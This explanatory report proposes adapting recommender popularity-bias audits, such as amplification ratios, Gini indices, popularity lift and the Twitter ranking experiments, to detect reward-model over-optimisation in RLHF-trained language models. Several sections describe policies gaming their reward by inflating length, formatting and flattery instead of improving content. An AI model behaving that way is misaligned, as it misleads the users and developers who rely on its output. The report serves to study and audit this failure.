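# Using recommender popularity-bias audits to detect reward-model over-optimisation

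## What popularity bias and reward-model over-optimisation are

A recommender system selects a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person, such as films on a streaming service's home page, products related to a purchase, or songs in a playlist. A reward model scores text produced by a language model, and developers use those scores to train the language model to produce higher-scoring text. Both systems learn from people's reactions, and both can end up favouring what has already done well more than its quality justifies. In recommenders this fault is called popularity bias, and researchers have many ways of measuring it. In language models it is one form of over-optimisation, which researchers mostly study by other means. Whether a popularity audit could also detect over-optimisation is an open question.

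### How a recommender comes to favour popular items

A recommender starts from a log of what each user clicked, bought, watched or rated. A machine-learning model learns patterns from that log and predicts which unseen items each user would click or rate highly. The service then shows the items with the highest predictions. A home page might have ten slots for a catalogue of ten thousand films, so a small difference in predicted interest can decide whether a film appears at all.

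Popularity usually means the number of interactions an item has in the dataset, according to *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, a review of 123 papers by Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024). A few items collect a large share of the interactions, and the many lesser-known ones make up the long tail. Much of this unevenness has ordinary causes, since one product may be better or cheaper than another and some films appeal to more people. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call this pre-existing skew natural bias.

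The skew towards popular items becomes a problem when a system adds to it. "Frequently bought together" suggestions, for example, promote best-sellers because the pairs that appear most often in sales records tend to include one. In a large field test at a North American retailer, described in the survey, a recommender raised sales of niche items but raised sales of popular items more, and the overall diversity of sales fell. New purchases then enter the log for the next round of training. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's past outputs shape its later training data. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes this loop as making popular items ever more popular.

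The term "popularity bias" has no agreed definition. Some authors use it for training data in which interactions are spread unevenly over items. Others use it for recommendations in which popular items fill too many slots. A few use it for the evaluation, because a measure such as precision, averaged over all users, gives a higher score to an algorithm that satisfies the majority and so overrates one that recommends popular items to everybody. Klimashevskaia and colleagues use the term only for the recommendations. An auditor has good reason to do the same, because this usage separates skewed recommendations from their causes.

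Some researchers count any emphasis on popular items as bias, while others count it only when the system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. The second definition requires a comparison. The exposure share is the fraction of everything shown that belongs to a given group of items. The base rate is the share that group would have without the system, and an auditor needs to state which comparison supplies it. The amplification ratio is the exposure share divided by the base rate. Suppose the hundred best-known films make up 20% of what people watch when they search for themselves and 40% of what the home page shows them. The amplification ratio is then 2, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean the system had not changed the films' share.

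A ratio of 2 does not by itself prove that the recommender is faulty. Popular items are often good, and recommending them is sensible when the service knows nothing about a new user.

### How ratings train a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects an action in each situation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. For whole answers, the policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Post-training is further training that gives a pretrained model particular capabilities. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result and supply the reward. Nobody can write such a checker for a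 tactful reply or a good poem, so developers have to learn the reward from human data.

That data consists of human or AI judgements of outputs, called preference data. A judgement usually compares two answers to the same prompt, but it can also be a single reaction such as a thumbs-up. Comparisons work well because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method of that name (RLHF).

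To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It assigns each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the answer's score. The predicted probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when the first scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the model to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.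 A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and any audit of a reward model has to work with comparisons.

In the next stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this can move the policy far from the model that training started with, which is called the reference policy. Developers measure the change by KL divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, then average over the answers the new policy writes. The standard objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, partly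 because rewards based on checking answers are harder to exploit.

Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO) also apply this kind of pressure. Best-of-n draws *n* answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. How far each answer's probability has moved serves as an implicit reward, so an auditor has no reward model to inspect but can compute scores from the probabilities under the trained and reference policies.

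### When more reward stops meaning better answers

A reward model's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for quality during optimisation. The gold reward is a more trusted measure of quality that developers hold back for checking. Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise after increases in the proxy reward stop raising the gold reward. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get a higher proxy reward on new prompts, but the proxy reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

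Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the effect its standard description. Human ratings are expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and from those labels they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and watched the gold score. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward *R* followed two curves:

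$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how strongly it later declines. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to *n* = 60,000.

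Larger reward models had a smaller β and so were harder to exploit. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty only moved the stopping point earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so an auditor cannot compare the two methods at equal KL divergence.

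Their explanation of the decline is similar to popularity bias. If longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model scores length highly, and optimisation keeps adding length well beyond the range where it helped. If length and quality merely share a cause, such as having more to say, selecting for length produces longer answers without more content.

The experiments treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so they could not reveal any gap between what judges choose and what people actually want. This limit is important for an audit because if human raters overvalue bulleted lists, a gold model built from their ratings will probably overvalue them too, and its scores may keep rising as responses use more of them.

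### What later work confirmed and changed

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-series models, and their coefficients can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The shape of the curves has held up better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of a gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a simple quadratic. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

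Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

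where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. While *K* is the smaller term, the ceiling rises with the square root of KL divergence, as in the early part of the 2022 curves. After that the data is the limit, and a slow one: with *p* at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by less than 40%. The bound levels off and does not itself produce the fall in quality, so it explains only half of the original picture.

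The accompanying experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* fit the peak gold reward almost perfectly (R² of 0.992), but log *M* fit nearly as well (0.990). The results suggest that returns to data diminish steeply, but they don't establish the exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and they again used a model in place of human judges.

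### A proposed correspondence

The two literatures can be connected through features. A feature is a property of a text output that an auditor can label present or absent, such as a bulleted list, praise for the user or a farewell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "survivor features" for traits like wordiness and deferential formatting, which still register after training has reduced many-sided human judgement to one number. These traits are easier to produce than better reasoning, so optimisation makes them more frequent. They would correspond to the popular items in a recommender system.

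| Recommender | Language model trained on ratings | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Output feature | A slot holds one item, but one answer can carry many features |
| Catalogue | Reference policy | A catalogue is a list; a reference policy already favours some features over others |
| Exposure | Probability of generation | An auditor counts slots directly but must estimate a probability from repeated samples |
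| Click count | Rating | Clicks accumulate with exposure; a comparison sets two answers side by side |

This correspondence is a proposal. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a recommender's popularity measures to a reward model, or to the general writing of a policy trained against one.

Several groups have measured popularity bias in language models that recommend films or products. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) had to build its own framework for this because the field had no agreed metric. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) is closer to this report's subject because its models went through preference optimisation, although the items they recommended were still entries in a catalogue. The training reduced popularity bias relative to the starting model, so preference training does not always favour popular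 items.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which all three wrong options are more famous than the right one. Across model families, the correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option was between −0.76 and −0.95. Some of this comes from the design, because when every wrong option is more popular, even random guessing would tend to produce a negative correlation.

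Research on reward models has documented the bias without using recommender terms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on pairs of answers that isolate a single feature, and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition under which raters' preference for agreement enters the reward and grows during training. The suspect feature in *One Bias After Another* (2026) is tied to frequency, because reward models respond to the phrasing of particular model families, and those families dominate the widely used open preference datasets. The clearest sign of amplification concerns length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF dramatically increases a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data, and an amplification ratio would measure that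 increase.

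## How recommender audits measure popularity bias

An auditor can look for popularity bias in two ways. Most academic work uses logs to compare the popularity of what a system recommends with the popularity of what people had already chosen. A few studies compare a ranked feed with a feed that has no ranking algorithm. Logs are much easier to obtain, but people's past choices may already reflect earlier recommendations. An unranked feed is a cleaner baseline, although it is hard to keep free of the algorithm's influence.

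### Exposure share in a worked example

Suppose a film service has 1,000 titles. The 100 most-watched titles form the head, and the other 900 form the long tail. A film's popularity is the fraction of users who have watched it, which is 0.30 for every head film and 0.02 for every tail film. Head films make up 50% of the average user's viewing history, which researchers call the user's profile, and 80% of the recommendations the average user receives.

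The exposure share of head films is therefore 80%. The amplification ratio is 80/10, or 8, with the catalogue as the base rate, and 80/50, or 1.6, with profiles as the base rate. The first ratio compares the service with one that picks films at random. Viewers already watch head films five times as often as random picking would suggest, so their own choices account for a factor of 5 in that ratio, and the recommendations add the remaining factor of 1.6.

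The 50% base rate depends on how the auditor averages. It is the mean of each user's own percentage, so a person who has watched ten films counts as much as one who has watched five hundred. Pooling all viewings gives 62.5%, because the average user has watched 30 head films (100 × 0.30) and 18 tail films (900 × 0.02). Both figures can be correct if people with long histories watch a larger share of head films. Using the pooled base rate lowers the ratio from 1.6 to 1.28.

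Klimashevskaia and colleagues report that many researchers set the boundary between head and tail at the top 20% of items, while others set it at 10% or even 1% and get different results. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because an exposure share cannot exceed 100%. The ratio of the head's exposure share to its catalogue share therefore cannot exceed 5 for a 20% head, 10 for a 10% head or 100 for a 1% head. Ratios against profiles are limited in the same way, so if a group of items already makes up half of the profiles, its ratio cannot exceed 2, and 1.6 is fairly close to that maximum.

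### Concentration is a different quantity

Several measures don't use a boundary. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) group them by how they define bias. One group measures how popular the recommended items are overall. A second measures how heavily the recommendations concentrate on a few items, whatever those items are. A third measures how far a user's recommendations depart from that user's history.

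The simplest overall measure is the average popularity of the recommended items. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244. An auditor needs a base rate to compare this with to tell whether the service promotes popular films too much.

Coverage and the Gini index both measure concentration. Coverage is the fraction of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one person. For the Gini index, an auditor counts how often the system recommended each of the *n* items, sorts the counts *c* from lowest to highest, and computes

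$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,c_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i}$$

The Gini index is 0 when every item is recommended equally often and approaches 1 when a single item fills every slot. If the film service recommends all head films equally often, and all tail films equally often, its Gini index is 0.7. Its coverage is 100% if each tail film is recommended to at least one user. The Herfindahl index and Shannon entropy also use each item's share of the recommendations. The Herfindahl index sums the squared shares, so the largest ones dominate it, while Shannon entropy is more sensitive to the small ones.

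None of these measures accounts for an item's past popularity. If the service gave 80% of its slots to 100 obscure films and divided the rest equally among the other 900 titles, the Gini index would still be 0.7, but the average popularity of the recommendations would fall from 0.244 to about 0.026. A high Gini index is therefore evidence that recommendations are concentrated on a small share of items, but an auditor needs separate evidence that those items were already popular.

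*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* compared four measures of popularity bias across 16 results from recommenders and prompts. The two based on average popularity ranked the systems very similarly. The Gini and Herfindahl measures, which here compared the spread of popularity in recommendations and profiles, correlated negatively with those two.

### Popularity lift

Popularity lift compares recommendations directly with what users chose themselves. It comes from Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020), in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation*. They first calculate the average popularity of the items in each user's profile, then average those figures over a group of users *G*. They call the result group average popularity. Writing θ(*i*) for the popularity of item *i*, Γ for a user's profile and Λ for the user's recommendations,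 the two averages are

$$GAP_p(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{u \in G}\frac{\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u}\theta(i)}{|\Gamma_u|} \qquad\qquad GAP_q(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{u \in G}\frac{\sum_{i \in \Lambda_u}\theta(i)}{|\Lambda_u|}$$

and popularity lift is the relative change from one to the other:

$$PL(G) = \frac{GAP_q(G) - GAP_p(G)}{GAP_p(G)}$$

In the film example, average popularity is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16 in the profile and 0.244 in the recommendations. Popularity lift is (0.244 − 0.16)/0.16 = 0.525, so the average recommended film is 52.5% more popular than the average film in a profile.

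A random recommender would score (0.048 − 0.16)/0.16, or −0.70, because most of the catalogue is obscure. It would therefore appear strongly biased towards niche films, even though it treats every film alike. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* found the same pattern in film ratings. On its logarithmic measure, random recommendations scored −4.02, while always recommending the most popular films scored only +1.46. A score of zero means that recommendations match people's habits, not that the system treats items equally.

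The paper also identifies two weaknesses in popularity lift. Equal shifts in opposite directions get scores of different sizes. In the film example, swapping the profiles and recommendations changes the lift from 0.525 to −0.34. The averages are also unstable when a few hits collect most of the interactions, because adding or removing one hit can change the result considerably. Both problems are reduced by taking the logarithm of each item's popularity before averaging, then subtracting the profile average from the recommendation average. This log popularity difference is 0.81 in the example and −0.81 when the two sides are swapped.

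Schirmer and colleagues' objection that the log popularity difference depends on the scale of the dataset is only partly right. If every film's count doubles, both averages rise by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The measure changes only when popularity grows unevenly, and then popularity lift changes as well.

| Measure | Comparison | Value in the film example |
|---|---|---|
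| Amplification ratio, catalogue | Head's exposure share against its share of titles | 8 |
| Amplification ratio, profiles | Head's exposure share against its share of the average profile | 1.6 |
| Coverage | Titles recommended at least once against all titles | 100% |
| Gini index | Recommendation counts against equal counts | 0.7 |
| Popularity lift | Average popularity of recommendations against profiles | 0.525 |
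| Log popularity difference | The same, with logarithms of popularity | 0.81 |

### Different users, different amounts of bias

An average across all users can hide large differences between groups. Abdollahpouri and colleagues divided users into ten groups by the average popularity of the films they had rated. Their two datasets contained about a million ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and about 174,000 ratings from 7,012 Yahoo Movies users. They ran four personalised algorithms and a fifth that recommended the most popular films to everyone. On both datasets, users with the most niche tastes had the highest popularity lift.

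Part of this result follows from the formula. Suppose everyone on the invented service receives the same mix of recommendations, with an average popularity of 0.244. A user with 20% head films in their profile has a profile average of 0.076 and a lift of 2.2. A user with 90% head films has a profile average of 0.272 and a lift of −0.10. An algorithm that ignores taste will always have its highest lift among niche users. Those users do get recommendations further from their habits, but dividing by their small profile average also widens the gap in lift.

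The study's genre results also matter for text, where an auditor would count features instead of individual items. Comedy was the most common genre in both datasets, mainly because there were many comedies, yet the algorithms did not amplify it. In the MovieLens data they amplified action, thriller, science fiction and adventure, because the most popular individual films, such as *Star Wars* and *The Matrix*, belonged to those genres. A category's frequency is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will amplify it, and the same may be true of a feature that is common in text but does not attract especially high ratings.

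### Comparing whole distributions

A person who watches both blockbusters and obscure documentaries can have the same average popularity score as someone who watches only moderately popular films, so some researchers compare full popularity distributions. One measure, user popularity deviation, groups items into low, medium and high popularity and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how the user's profile and recommendations are distributed across these groups. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two.

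Schirmer and colleagues criticise this measure because it doesn't show whether recommendations have moved towards popular films or away from them. With head and tail as the only two categories, raising the head's share from 50% to 80% gives a divergence of about 0.05, and so does cutting it from 50% to 20%. The measure also misses changes within a category. If a service replaced every head film it recommended with the single most popular film, the divergence would stay the same because each category would keep its share.

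Their alternative, popularity quantile calibration, uses each user's recommendations to set the points of comparison. Suppose half of a user's recommendations have fewer than 300 ratings. If half of the films in that user's profile also have fewer than 300, the two match at this point. If 70% of them do, the recommendations are too popular for this user. Repeating the comparison at other percentiles produces a curve. It lies on the diagonal where the two match, above it where the recommendations are too popular, and below it where they are too obscure. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it means the recommendations vary less in popularity than the user's history. Averaging the squared gaps from the diagonal gives one number, the popularity calibration error. Squaring again hides whether the recommendations are too popular or too obscure, so an auditor also needs to look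 at the curve.

The experiments used a standard sequence-based recommender, trained on four datasets of films, beers and places in Tokyo. On three of them, the recommender favoured items less popular than those in users' histories. Two existing corrections that lower the popularity of recommended items for every user made this mismatch worse. An auditor who assumes that every recommender over-promotes popular items could therefore recommend a harmful correction.

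All of these measures treat a user's profile as a record of what the user wants. The feedback loop makes this assumption questionable, because a recommender that has filled a profile with popular films will appear well matched to the user. There is also little evidence about what the scores mean to users. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that research on popularity bias relies overwhelmingly on stored data, and they describe two user studies in which the computed measures often correlated poorly with what people noticed.

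### Twitter's unranked control group

Twitter had a better base rate for its own system. When it began using machine learning to rank the home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts and reposts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. This control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. A random 4% of accounts with the ranked feed served as the treatment group. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Twitter, used this long-running experiment to measure how ranking changed the reach of politicians and news sources.

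They counted people reached. A person had seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For a set of tweets *T*, let *N* be the number of people in each group who saw at least one of them on a given day. Amplification is

$$a(T) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{treatment}}(T)+1}{4\,N_{\text{control}}(T)+4}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

The 4 adjusts for the larger treatment group. A result of 0% means the tweets reached the same proportion of both groups, and 100% means ranking doubled their reach. Converting the percentage to a decimal and adding 1 gives a ratio like the one in the film example.

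The extra 1 and 4 prevent division by zero, but they also lower the result for tweets that few people see. If 40 people in the treatment group and 10 in the control group see a politician's tweets, the proportions are equal, but the formula gives 41/44 − 1, or about −7%, instead of 0. The effect is negligible for large audiences, but an auditor who uses the same formula for rare features could mistake it for suppression.

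The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% (a ratio of 1.43) for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, followed by the United Kingdom, where it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Leaving out senior politicians in those two countries did not change the pattern.

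Every party in the comparison gained reach. Many groups can reach more people at once because the ranked feed can keep older tweets and add tweets from accounts a person does not follow. If the audit instead measured each party's share of all slots, and the parties filled every slot, one party's gain would be another's loss. Since all parties can gain reach together, a positive figure for one party is weak evidence of favouritism, and comparing the parties is more informative.

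### Why parties and individual politicians gave different results

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they no longer found a significant association with party. They used a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those produced by shuffling party labels at random. Some politicians were amplified by up to 400%, while others reached fewer people than they would have in an unranked feed.

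Both results can hold because audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and ranking raises every politician's audience from 100 people to 150. In the first party, the two politicians' audiences never overlap, so the party's reach grows from 200 to 300, an amplification of 50%. In the second party, both politicians reach the same 100 people without ranking but separate audiences of 150 with it, so the party's reach grows from 100 to 300. That is an amplification of 200%, even though each politician's audience grew by the same amount as in the first party.

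Neither calculation suits every purpose. Party reach shows how many people encounter a party at all, but a few very active accounts can dominate it. The individual comparison gives an obscure legislator the same weight as a party leader, and finding no difference does not prove that the parties' members fared equally. The same problem arises with text whenever features overlap. The share of answers with any kind of flattery can rise sharply even if each kind becomes only slightly more common, because a model may spread the different kinds over more answers.

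### Interference between the groups

Randomised experiments ordinarily rely on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Twitter's experiment violated it because people in the control group followed people with ranked feeds and saw what they reposted. If ranking made a politician's tweet more visible, more people reposted it, and some of those reposts appeared in unranked feeds.

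Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to make the groups look more alike, so their figures would understate the effect of ranking. This is reasonable, but they present it as intuition and did not estimate the size of the error. Two other features of the experiment probably have the same effect. Control users still received algorithmic suggestions in search, notifications and recommendations of accounts to follow. Treatment users could temporarily switch ranking off, and the analysis still counted them as treated.

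Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking system over the years, so the treatment changed partly because of the experiment itself. The 2020 figures describe the system during those months and may not apply to earlier or later versions, though this doesn't invalidate the comparison.

### An audit from outside the company

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, without access to Twitter's internal experiment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from an unranked feed. Each participant then rated both sets in random order. Some took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of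 feeds.

Comparing two feeds for the same person removes differences between users, which a comparison of separate groups can only average out. The researchers also registered their main hypotheses in advance. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. The standard deviation measures how much users' unranked feeds differed from one another. Readers judged 18% of unranked tweets and 26% of ranked ones to be at least slightly angry, an amplification ratio of about 1.4. Among political tweets, the share with hostility towards the other side rose from 37% to 44%, a ratio of 1.2. Labels from GPT-4 led to similar conclusions.

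Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They preferred the ranked selection by 0.06 standard deviations across all tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the unranked selection by 0.18. They did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the unranked feed. This is stronger evidence of a fault than an exposure ratio alone, because the system showed people more of something they said they valued less. Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the service, even though participants in this audit liked its selection of political tweets less.

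Stated preferences have their own biases, however. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and the audit captured each feed at only a few moments. As in Twitter's experiment, the unranked feed used as the base rate already reflected some of the algorithm's influence. People often follow accounts they first found through ranking, and authors may learn to write posts that rank well.

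### Why like counts are hard to interpret

This audit's supplementary tables appear to measure popularity bias directly. The median tweet had 39 likes in the unranked feed and 744 in the ranked feed, about 19 times as many. The means were 2,500 and 16,912, nearly 7 times as many.

The ranked tweets were also older, with a median age of 899 minutes (about 15 hours) compared with 92 minutes for the unranked tweets. Likes accumulate over time, so a feed of older tweets would have higher counts even if the algorithm ignored popularity. Dividing median likes by median age gives 0.83 likes per minute for ranked tweets and 0.42 for unranked ones, which reduces the ratio of ranked to unranked likes from 19 to about 2.

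That calculation is crude. If a tweet collects most of its likes soon after publication, dividing by age understates the popularity of older tweets, and the real difference is larger than a factor of 2. The medians for likes and age may also come from different tweets. A fairer comparison would use each tweet's likes at the same age, such as one hour after posting. Some of those likes would still result from ranking, since a tweet the algorithm promotes has more chances to collect them. The best evidence would be each tweet's like count just before the algorithm first promoted it, but the published tables do not include it.

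The conclusion also depends on the measure of popularity. Tweets in the ranked feed had more likes, but their authors had fewer followers and were less often verified. The median author had about 93,000 followers, compared with 140,000 in the unranked feed, and the share of verified authors fell from 50% to 39%. News organisations lost the most exposure. Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' unranked feeds and 14 times in their ranked ones. An unranked feed favours accounts that post often, so this fall reflects that bias in the baseline as well as the algorithm's ranking.

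### What an account-level comparison can explain

Elon Musk's account moved strongly in the other direction. Musk had bought Twitter a few months earlier, and his account appeared 151 times in the unranked feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, roughly 8% of all the slots collected. During the study, the technology publication Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The amplification ratio of 9 alone cannot show whether the cause was a deliberate rule or a model trained on clicks.

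*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined such differences by account, using data from the 2023 audit and matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. These participants saw about 11,800 different accounts in their ranked feeds, compared with 22,900 in their unranked feeds. A measure of how strongly exposure centred on the most widely seen account rose from 0.24 in the unranked feeds to 0.46 in the ranked ones, largely because of Musk.

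Right-leaning accounts gained more reach than left-leaning ones, as in Twitter's earlier experiment. The researchers then used a regression to separate political leaning from other characteristics of 2,667 accounts. Accounts gained reach if they posted more content that stirred up conflict or if Musk had replied to or reposted them. After controlling for these factors, as well as verification and posting style, right-leaning accounts gained no more reach than neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still lost reach.

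The regression makes a simple preference for right-leaning accounts less likely, but it doesn't show that the ranking had a politically neutral effect. If an algorithm promotes conflict and one side posts more of it, that side gains exposure even if the algorithm wasn't designed to favour it. The evidence on causes is also limited. The model explained about a quarter of the variation between accounts, and its measure of conflict came from a language model that the researchers had checked against one person's labels for 200 tweets.

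## Choosing what to count and the base rate to compare it with

An auditor of a language model has to decide when two different texts count as the same thing, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Recommender audits can count the same item repeatedly. The Twitter audits could follow one account through two feeds, and a song on a streaming service stays the same song as it gathers plays. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a Llama-2 model in its experiments, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different strings of ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but so many make sense that an auditor who counted exact answers would see nearly every one only once.

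### Exact answers, clusters and features

Counting exact answers works for short, closed tasks such as multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and requests for a single word. Christian and colleagues, for example, looked for the tokens that reward models score highest in reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) doubt that these results extend to the prompts people normally write.

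The probability of a longer answer's exact wording is also hard to interpret, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and so shrinks quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token answer is about 70,000 times as probable as a 100-token answer, even if both recommend the same film.

An auditor can instead group answers into clusters by meaning and count, for example, every answer that recommends coffee. This suits questions with a moderate number of distinct answers, such as requests for a recommendation or an opinion. Each answer belongs to one cluster, so the shares add up to 100%, as they do for slots on a home page. But the result depends on how finely the auditor divides the clusters. Suppose a reference policy recommends espresso in 15% of its answers, filter coffee in 10% and latte in 5%, and the trained policy recommends each in 20%. The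 amplification ratio for coffee as a whole is 60/30, or 2, but the ratios for the three drinks are 1.3, 2 and 4.

Clusters are also tied to a question, since grouping answers about coffee with answers about tax law isn't useful. Features such as bulleted lists or praise for the user recur across almost any set of prompts, so they are the most practical unit for a general audit. They resemble film genres more than films, and like genres they overlap. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) report in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, that researchers usually divide a film among its genres, so a film with four genres adds a quarter to each. Abdollahpouri and colleagues instead count every genre in full.

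For text, it is better to count every feature in full than to divide one count among the features in an answer. If a model starts adding bold type to every answer that already contains a list, the share of lists would fall by half under divided counts, although lists are as common as before. Under full counts, the shares can add up to more than 100%, so an auditor has to treat each feature as a separate yes-or-no property. It also helps to define each feature precisely, such as by counting a list only if it has at least three bulleted or numbered lines.

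### Features chosen in advance and features found in the data

The simplest approach is to list beforehand the features that the reward model may favour. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined lists, links, bold text and emojis, and found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all had strong biases towards particular formats. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias. Best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of DPO then exploited such biases, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

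A short program can detect most of these features, and a fixed list lets an auditor compare one model version with the next. But the list misses any feature the auditor didn't think of. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose among answers written to reflect different values, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than other answers. Few auditors would have listed that feature, but Movva and colleagues found it with a method that extracts features from the preference data itself.

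Their method converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference. About four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature based on five pairs in which it is strongly active, for example as "uses emojis". A second language model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its activity. Finally, a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

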